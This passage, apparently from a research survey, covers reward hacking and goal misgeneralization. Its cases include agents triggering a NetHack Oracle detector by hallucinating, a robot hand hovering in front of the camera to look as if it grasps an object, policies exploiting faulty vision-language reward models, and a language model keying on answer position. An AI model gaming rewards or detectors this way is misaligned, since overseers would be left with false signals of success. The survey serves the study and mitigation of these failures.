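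p_A·R − c_A > p_T·R − c_T.

If p_A is 0.3, as in the experiment, and an honest agent would find the Oracle in 10% of runs, then with negligible penalties a reward of 50 makes hallucinating worth 15 on average and searching honestly worth 5. Raising the reward to 1,000 makes them worth 300 and 100. A larger reward only widens the gap, because the detector also gives it when something only looks like the Oracle.

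The penalty for pressing Enter in this task was small compared with the expected reward. Each press had a 1 in 385 chance of earning 50 points, or about 0.13 points on average. If the penalty for actions that take no game time had its published value, each press lost 0.001 points. The designers would have had to raise that penalty about 130-fold before pressing Enter stopped being worthwhile, and the larger penalty would also have applied to every agent that walked into a wall.

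The comparison doesn't predict what a particular agent will learn, since the agent also has to find the easier method during training. Agents trained on the second prompt evidently didn't find it, or at least didn't settle on it. The problem also exists outside games, where a detector that uses camera images has the same weakness if the agent can put a picture in front of the lens.

Making an item merely appear can be less attractive when an agent later needs the real one, as with an OpenAI Minecraft agent that Dharna and colleagues also describe. The agent received rewards for obtaining items, and the detector checked whether an item had appeared in its inventory. By clicking on an item in the game's recipe book and quickly closing the inventory, the agent could make the item appear there without crafting it. The detector counted this as success, but the agent couldn't use the item. After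 collecting the reward for a crafting table this way, it had no real table on which to make a pickaxe.

A version of the agent first trained on videos of the opening minutes of human games didn't take this shortcut. It made real tables and tools, which led to larger rewards later. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that has learned to earn those later rewards reliably will abandon the shortcut even if it rediscovers it. In the Oracle task, the run ended as soon as D fired, so the agent never had to do anything afterwards that required a real Oracle. If the task had continued and rewarded the agent for buying one of her hints, the agent couldn't have earned that reward from a hallucinated Oracle.

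### Changes to the test

Klissarov and colleagues fixed the test by also requiring that the agent not be hallucinating when it stands by the Oracle. They called this version "oracle-sober". Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards still succeeded in some runs, but less often than before, so the original success rate did not measure how well they could find the Oracle.

The added condition rules out one known way of producing the glyph without the Oracle. Checking the game's internal record of the neighbouring creature would be a more general fix, because changes to the display wouldn't affect it, but the designer would need access to data that the environment doesn't provide by default.

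Zheng and colleagues later kept the original test when they evaluated ONI, an agent that collects a language model's judgments during training instead of beforehand. They included the Oracle task "for completeness", but noted that agents could solve it by reward hacking. The best-performing version of ONI did well on it, though not as well as Motif, and an agent trained on the task reward alone failed completely. Success rates alone can show which method is better at triggering D, but not which is better at finding the Oracle.

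Motif's lead authors and several of their colleagues changed the target instead. For *MaestroMotif* (2024), a later system that learns separate skills and combines them, they replaced the task of reaching the Oracle with reaching Delphi. They explained that players have to pass through Delphi to win the game but don't have to interact with the Oracle. They didn't give the hallucination exploit as the reason. An agent can complete the new task by getting down to the Oracle's level, without going near her.

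## Learned models that judge whether the named thing is present

The code that tested for the Oracle looked for her symbol on the screen, but a camera image contains no such symbol. If a robot's reward depends on whether it is holding a red cube, the detector D has to classify the image from its pixels, and nobody can write rules for what a held cube looks like from every angle. Designers therefore often use a trained model as D. This saves much of the work of writing a reward function, but the designer no longer knows exactly what makes D give a positive result.

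### From a sentence to a reward

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on both images and text. CLIP, an influential early family of such models, has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the lists for an image and its caption point in similar directions, and the lists for mismatched pairs point in different directions.

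To use CLIP as a reward function, the designer writes a sentence naming the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and encodes it once. At each step of training, the program takes an image of the current state s, encodes it, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

R(s) = cos(f(image), g(text)) = f(image) · g(text) / (‖f(image)‖ ‖g(text)‖).

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is a list's length as a vector. The reward is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

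In an invented example with only three numbers per list, the sentence has the encoding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5.

| Image | Encoding | Length | Dot product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 14 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Robot standing | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 10 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |

Over 100 steps, kneeling earns about 93 points and standing about 67, so training favors kneeling. A posture that scored 0.95 per step would earn more than either, regardless of how it looked to a person.

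The third number stands for features that the sentence doesn't mention, such as the background. If unfamiliar graphics raised it to 6 in both images, the rewards would fall to 0.42 and 0.31. The kneeling image would still get the higher reward, but the gap would shrink from 0.27 to 0.11.

### Eight tasks for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method without training CLIP further. They gave a simulated humanoid eight tasks, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 runs per task and counted a run as successful if the humanoid did the task for at least half the time.

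The robot succeeded in every run at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs, but never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspected that the robot's round feet made standing on one leg very hard or even impossible. They blamed CLIP for the failures with hands on hips and crossed arms, because both postures look much like ordinary standing.

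With the simulator's original graphics, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Adding a second sentence that described the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot", and shrinking the parts of the image encoding that did not help distinguish the two sentences also brought the reward closer to human labels.

Model size mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, the robot learned to kneel only with the largest, and the other three had a success rate of 0%. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, so it would have been hard to predict from that agreement how large the model had to be for training to work.

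Rocamonde and colleagues called these rewards "remarkably robust" when the model was large enough, but left studying their robustness under optimization to future work. The five successes show that training does not always find a harmful error in D. But these tasks had only one robot to look at, and no second object that the robot could act on by mistake.

### False positives in newer reward models

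Newer systems often show a vision-language model a video and ask whether the robot has completed the task, or ask for a score from 1 to 5. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tested one such judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They took three demonstrations of a robot moving a can to its proper place and cut them into clips that ended at different moments. The model recognized every completed task, but also judged 26.1% of the unfinished ones complete. On tasks like this, it often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the object.

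This error rate does the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's first 1,000 attempts succeed and the same error rate applies. The model rewards all 10 successes and about 258 of the 990 failures, so about 96% of the rewards go to failures. In another task, nut assembly, Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies on the model's judgments alone. The predicted reward rose, but the policies never completed the task.

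To repair this, they had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and kept the versions that caused fewer errors on the demonstrations. For the can, this cut false positives to 0%, but the judge then recognized only 68.8% of the real successes. Those figures come from the demonstrations used to choose the wording, so they probably overstate the judge's accuracy. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions also did better on several tasks, which is better evidence. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, these policies matched policies trained with a hand-defined success test.

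Some of the rewritten instructions were inaccurate descriptions. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. A name in such an objective refers to whatever the model associates with it, which may not be what a person would mean.

Even an accurate rewording of the instruction can change a model's verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 videos of real robots and wrote roughly nine paraphrases of the instruction for each. They counted how often a model gave the same video a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. The table shows results for synonyms and for larger changes, which replaced a description of the action with one of the desired result, or the reverse.

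| Model | Contradictory verdicts, synonyms | Contradictory verdicts, action and result swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-4B, trained to score robot videos | 3.4% | 8.6% |

Stronger general models now exist, but Jeung and colleagues found that neither size nor explicit reasoning reliably made models more consistent. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 contradicted itself more often than the 12-billion-parameter version. Training on scored robot videos seems to have helped more, since the small RoboReward models were among the most consistent.

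These models are also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested a model on images of a robot closing a faucet. When the arm was close to its position in expert demonstrations, the model classified every image correctly. When the arm was far from it, the model accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its answers did not distinguish success from failure. An agent learning from scratch spends most of its time in such positions.

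Liu and colleagues dealt with this by consulting the model less often. Their system generates a video of the task succeeding from the current starting point, and queries the model only if the agent reaches a state that resembles the end of that video. It also gives the model the starting image and the generated success image for comparison. In a separate test on the faucet, reference images raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. The full system outperformed other vision-language rewards on all 12 simulated tasks and 3 real ones.

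These models make mistakes in both directions. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as intended. False positives like the first teach the wrong behavior, while missed successes weaken the learning signal.

### Why test accuracy doesn't carry over to training

A detector's test accuracy is an average over a collected set of images. Training makes high-reward images more common, whether or not the detector is right about them.

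Suppose D wrongly judges the goal to be present in 1 of every 1,000 failed situations, and the agent can reach 10,000 such situations. Ten of them then earn the full reward. If one of the ten is easier to reach than the goal, an agent that finds it can return to it in every run. D is then wrong every time, although it hasn't changed and would still judge 99.9% of the original failures correctly.

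The same thing happens when a learned model replaces the environment instead of the reward function. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting fireballs, but these movements would not have worked in the real game. They led to states unlike the network's training data, where its predictions were wrong.

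### The wrong drawer

Developers can check a learned reward by testing whether it separates successes from failures and by watching whether the success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the reward passes both checks. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Before training with this reward, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and the upper one instead in 14.1%.

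| Reward during training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points, within the margin of error |

Robometer would have looked good to a developer who watched only the success rate. The problem also carried over to a real robot arm, which made the wrong-drawer mistake in 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, up from 8.3% before it. After training on the simulator's record instead, the rate was 10.0%.

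Robometer's overall accuracy looked good because most failures were easy to recognize. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But against a wrong-drawer failure, a success scored higher only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17% of all failures, and successes beat the other failures about 91% of the time, so the average hides the weak spot:

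0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect of training with a standard result. Suppose the training method maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting behavior. The best policy then produces each run τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where π₀(τ) is the run's probability under the starting policy and r(τ) is its reward. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

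Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If we simplify by giving every run its group's average score and set β = 0.5, the three groups' shares are multiplied by 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43, then rescaled to total 100%. Successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. This is close to what happened in training, although β = 0.5 is only illustrative.

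The calculation shows that wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if D doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. Under weak optimization, a kind of failure becomes more common whenever it scores above the average of the runs it can replace. Stronger optimization can make things worse. In another set of runs, as training concentrated on the highest-scoring behavior, wrong-drawer failures took over and the success rate fell.

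Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict the results of training before it began. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted that Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. After training, these stacks had risen from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Such a prediction requires a person or simulator to label a few hundred runs of the starting policy, while a single training session uses 5,040 runs.

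Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had tried to prevent this kind of error in *Robometer*. They trained the model on more than a million videos, and sometimes paired a video with the instruction for a different task and set the correct progress score to zero. But a model can learn to reject a video of table-wiping under the instruction "open the middle drawer" without learning what "middle" means. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

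They also found a fix for policies trained in simulation. After each run, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns little reward, because the drawer looks closed in the new images. With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset each object separately.

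### The hand in front of the camera

People make similar mistakes when they judge whether the named thing is present. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from a reward function fitted to people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

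In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The judges saw only this one view and could not tell how far apart the gripper and the object were. Their approval went into the reward function, so the robot was rewarded for hovering in front of the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

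### Would a robust classifier solve the problem?

One could reply that these cases only show that current detectors are poor. If a classifier still recognized the named thing correctly while a system searched for its mistakes, maximizing the classifier's output would produce the real thing.

Research on adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, gives this reply some support. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier label a cat as a dog. Training on altered images makes classifiers harder to fool. If researchers change a picture of a cat until one of these classifiers labels it a dog, the result often looks somewhat like a dog to people too. A robot also has fewer options than an attacker who can edit every pixel, because it can only change the image by moving things.

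Adversarial training usually protects a classifier only against small changes to pixels, and classifiers trained this way still make more mistakes on altered images than on ordinary ones. Opening a different drawer from the one in the instruction changes the image a great deal, and the result is an ordinary picture. A classifier that resists pixel changes could still ignore which drawer was named.

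The drawer case suggests that better detectors can help when the image contains the necessary information. Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for this task on the simulator's labels. It gave wrong-drawer runs below-average scores, and training on its scores increased successes without increasing wrong-drawer runs. But the developers first had to know about the failure and label examples of it.

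A classifier can't recover information missing from its input. If a hovering gripper and a real grasp produce the same image, even a perfect classifier has to give them the same reward. The white lines helped by changing what the camera recorded. The Oracle task had the same limitation, since the screen did show her symbol.

A more cautious approach is to reward the agent only when the classifier is confident, similar to how Liu and colleagues avoid asking about unfamiliar states. This should help when the classifier's errors come with low confidence, but in the drawer task they did not. Robometer's recommended training recipe treats a run as successful when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of runs, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

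## Agents that learn a different target from the one rewarded

The robot that opened the wrong drawer learned from a judge that often scored that drawer as highly as the right one. An agent can also learn the wrong target when its detector makes no mistakes, as the office robot did when it learned to go to Ada's desk. Langosco and colleagues showed this in simple video games. They presented their results as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and much of the later work builds on them.

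### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the run. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

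When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The agent had learned to cope with new obstacles by training on varied layouts, but the coin had been at the end of every training level.

Because the agent sometimes touched the coin by accident, the researchers measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than expected from this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference between the results for visible and invisible coins.

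The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, the random coins only slightly reduce the average reward for always running to the end. If an agent that does this happens to touch a randomly placed coin 40% of the time, it averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4 = 9.88 points, while an agent that always gets the coin averages 10. The random coins evidently helped because running to the end often earned nothing in those few levels.

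The new positions also didn't have to cover the whole level. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. Levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour are distinguishing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies regret-based training as a way to use these levels without knowing the proxy beforehand.

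### Cheese, lines and gems

In another game, the agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, using a larger region each time. An agent that went to the corner would now often have to search for the cheese. To the researchers' surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

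This result looks less encouraging than the one for CoinRun, where a few randomly placed coins made a large difference. One reason may be that those coins could be anywhere in the level. Slightly enlarging the region of the maze where the cheese can appear still leaves it near the corner, so going to the corner first remains a good way to find it.

In the next experiment, the agent trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. In testing, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

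This was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines rather than yellow things.

### Keys that no longer open anything

The keys-and-chests game shows that an agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. It earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

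With three keys and six chests, for example, every key opens another chest, so the agent should collect all the keys. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, but the trained agent still made a detour to collect them before opening the last chest. The detour alone loses little reward, because with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 100 steps later is worth only about 10% less. But the game also displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

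Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a grid game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. An agent trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around it. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept favoring shields over apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and it stopped favoring shields once the monsters were gone.

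The training data contained evidence against the proxy in both games. Agents earned points for opening chests, not for picking up keys, and shields never earned points either. But keys and shields led to points so reliably during training that agents that overvalued them still did well.

### Two proxies in one agent

The agents in these experiments each had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the actor and critic had different targets, even though training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor.

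Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor that shared the critic's target would have stopped at the wall or turned back.

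The critic had therefore learned to value being next to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Anyone who examined the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would have reached the wrong conclusion about the actor. This also means that an actor can misgeneralize even if its critic has learned the correct values.

### Following the wrong partner

The researchers had designed the coin, cheese and key experiments to produce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues report a case that arose in an agent built for a different purpose, where the wrong target was another player. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the correct order, which changes from run to run. It gains points for visiting the next sphere in the order and loses points for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned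 to follow it. The partner sometimes left partway through a run, so the agent also learned to remember the order.

In testing, the agent followed a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. It kept collecting penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could observe the points it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and explore by itself.

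The agent could still navigate well, so it lost points by following the wrong partner. It would have lost fewer if it had stopped working altogether. When the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place, which would usually earn about zero points.

The agent's designers had never rewarded it for following anyone, but they had also trained it to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. They suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent would have to learn whom to follow.

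### What decides which cue wins

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong target even when the reward is correct, but not how to predict which target it will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that occur more often during training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal online post, suggests that training favors simple goals because they fix fewer of a network's parameters. More settings of the network are then compatible with a simple goal, so training is more likely to find one of them. This idea was untested when the post was written, and a commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

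Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of earlier training. They trained agents in small mazes, each containing one goal object in one of three colours and one of four shapes. They first trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second goal for another 3 million steps. In further experiments, they trained 190 agents in mazes that also contained an unrewarded object.

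After training, the researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. There were 24 objects, including some with a new colour or one of two new shapes, and each agent did 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs. For most pairs, the training reward doesn't define a correct choice. For example, if an agent was trained only to reach a red cross, the reward doesn't determine whether it should choose a blue cross or a red ring.

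The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent, as in chess ratings. These scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. But this depended on the features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The two studies used different shapes and networks, so they don't establish a general preference for colour or shape.

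To predict the choices from an agent's training history, Brown and Young built a simple model. Each colour and each shape has a value for the agent, and an object's value is the sum of the two. When the agent can reach objects a and b, the model predicts that it will reach a first with probability

e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal g raises its value towards a fixed level V. If training continues until the goal reaches that level, the value of any object or feature x changes to

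v_new(x) = v_old(x) + (V − v_old(g)) · K(x, g) / K(g, g).

K measures how similarly the network treats two things, and the researchers estimated it from the agents' choices. The bracketed term is the value the goal still lacks, so it is smaller if the agent already values the goal because of something it learned earlier.

The next table shows results calculated from their estimates of K for three training histories that all end with a red cross. Values are in units of V. The calculation starts every feature at zero, although the fitted starting value was slightly negative.

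| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In every row, the red cross is worth 1, so the three agents should do equally well on their final task. But the agent that started with blue diamonds still values blue things and diamonds. The agent that started with red diamonds already values red, so it learns much less about crosses. This agent should tend to choose a red ring over a blue cross, while the agent that trained only on the red cross should tend to choose the blue cross. The trained agents kept their earlier values, and when both goals shared a feature, they came to value that feature more and the new one less.

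The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when Brown and Young rescaled the results to leave out runs that reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, and one that used both stages but not their order scored 87.1%. An agent's full training history therefore helps a great deal in predicting its choices. The order of the stages adds little on average, though it clearly matters when the two goals share a feature.

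The model also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well after the researchers had fitted it only to one-stage agents. However, all the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm in one kind of maze, and each training history had only one run. The model also treats colour and shape as separate contributions, which may not work for goals that can't be separated this way.

### Cues in the training of language models

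Language models can also learn to base a behaviour on a feature that merely accompanies the reason for it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer questions using a web search tool and a tool that runs Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions asked for facts, for which search is useful, and half were maths problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

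In each training run, the researchers added the same irrelevant text to every factual question. They then tested whether adding this text to a maths problem made the trained model search the web. The maths problems used in training came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of maths problems that the model did not train on.

| Added text | DeepMath: searches per 100 problems, with and without the text | GSM8K: the same |
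|---|---|---|
| A source line with a web index number | 22.6 and 2.7 | 40.1 and 0.9 |
| An instruction on how to mark the final answer | 23.4 and 1.7 | 9.5 and 0.0 |
| A tag with the word "reference" | 9.5 and 1.8 | 21.3 and 1.2 |

The text had little effect on models that had trained without it. Adding text that suggested Python code to the maths problems instead had little effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at those problems, whereas its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Adding the code-like text to factual questions led to at most 3.5 extra searches per 100 maths problems, so the meaning of the text apparently mattered too. These comparisons used one training run per condition.

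Counterexamples were less effective than in CoinRun. When 20% of the training questions with the answer-marking instruction were maths problems, the instruction still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 percentage points, but at 30% the effect disappeared. The difference probably arises because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, while a model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues removed most of the needless searches by having another language model judge each tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call.

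Yang and colleagues call this shortcut learning rather than goal misgeneralization, and the narrower term seems right. The model still usually solved the maths problems, so it had learned an unnecessary step more than a different target. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun, in which a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for those questions, but the model learned to target the answer's position.

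### Goals or habits?

Some of these agents may not have goals at all. The CoinRun agent could simply have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The wall experiment supports this reading, because an agent trying to reach the end of the level would have no reason to continue past it. The distinction between a goal and a habit doesn't matter under the definition Shah and colleagues use, which doesn't require an inner goal, but it does matter for predicting what an agent will do next. If the usual route is blocked, an agent with a goal can find another, while an agent with only a habit may fail.

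Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for telling these apart. It compares two explanations of a path τ. On the first, an "agent" chose its moves to reach some goal R. On the second, a "device" followed a fixed rule d that maps what it observes to a move. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible goals or rules:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

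The sums run over all goals R and all rules d, and η is the weight of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the reward in the new setting be low and that p_agt exceed p_dev on average.

The idea is that a goal can explain a long path cheaply. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, there are at most 400 places to aim for, so a correct guess has a probability of at least 1 in 400. Guessing a path of 15 moves one at a time, with four directions to choose from, succeeds about once in a billion attempts. The researchers tried the test on such a grid, with these results:

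| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation. The test classified the path to the wrong place as goal-directed and the wandering path as the product of a device, as the researchers intended.

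This answers only part of the objection, because a program generated these paths to imitate different failures, and the researchers did not apply the test to the networks they had trained on CoinRun or the mazes. The devices in the test could observe only the type of square in front of them, and a richer set of habits might have explained some paths better. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to include and how to weight them.

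The cheese maze is better evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Its paths branch and turn, so an agent often has to move left or down to reach the upper right corner. An agent with a fixed habit of moving up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. An agent that reliably reaches that corner in unfamiliar mazes must be using the layout to choose its route.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of one of the maze agents from Langosco's team. During this agent's training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five area at the upper right. According to Brown and Young, Mini's team found "motivational-circuits", parts of the network connected with what the agent pursues. This supports the view that at least some of these agents contain something more specific than a tendency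 to move in one direction. This evidence doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which trained on a different game and could do well with a much simpler rule.

The consistent preferences in Brown and Young's experiments are compatible with two descriptions. The agent may value some objects more than others, or its network may respond more strongly to some shapes and colours. Either would produce choices that fit a single ranking, so we can't tell from the scores alone which description is better.

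## When training can rule out the wrong target

In CoinRun, agents ran past the coin much less often once 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how common such levels have to be, and whether a different training method could work with fewer. They prove two theorems and compare training methods in small mazes. They assume that the reward is always correct, so the agent can fail only by learning the wrong target.

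### Levels that separate two goals

A level, written θ, is one complete setting of the environment, such as a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. The true goal is a reward function that expresses what the designer wants, such as reaching the cheese. The proxy goal is another reward function for the same levels, such as one that rewards reaching the corner.

Let J(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret of π in θ is how much less it earns than the best policy for that level:

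Regret(π, θ) = max J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training in that level can't penalize a mouse for heading to the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret of more than C on the true goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that seeks the corner can go there, stay until the run ends and earn no reward.

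One such policy is enough because others may do well by luck. If walls block off the corner, all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, whether they fetch the cheese or avoid it.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. The rest are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

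### Why a good average is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a policy as trained if its average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that counts as trained is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and loses more than βC on average after the shift.

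To prove this, they construct the policy. In non-distinguishing levels, it does whatever is best for the proxy goal and loses nothing. In C-distinguishing levels, it follows one of the policies that are optimal for the proxy goal but have a regret above C. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, so

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α ≤ ε,

average loss after the shift > (1 − β) · 0 + β · C = βC.

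Suppose that 1 in 1,000 training levels is distinguishing, so α = 0.001, and that ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in training, a tenth of the tolerance. After training, every level is distinguishing, and the mouse loses more than 0.9. A developer who looked only at the average training return could hardly tell this mouse from one that had learned to find the cheese.

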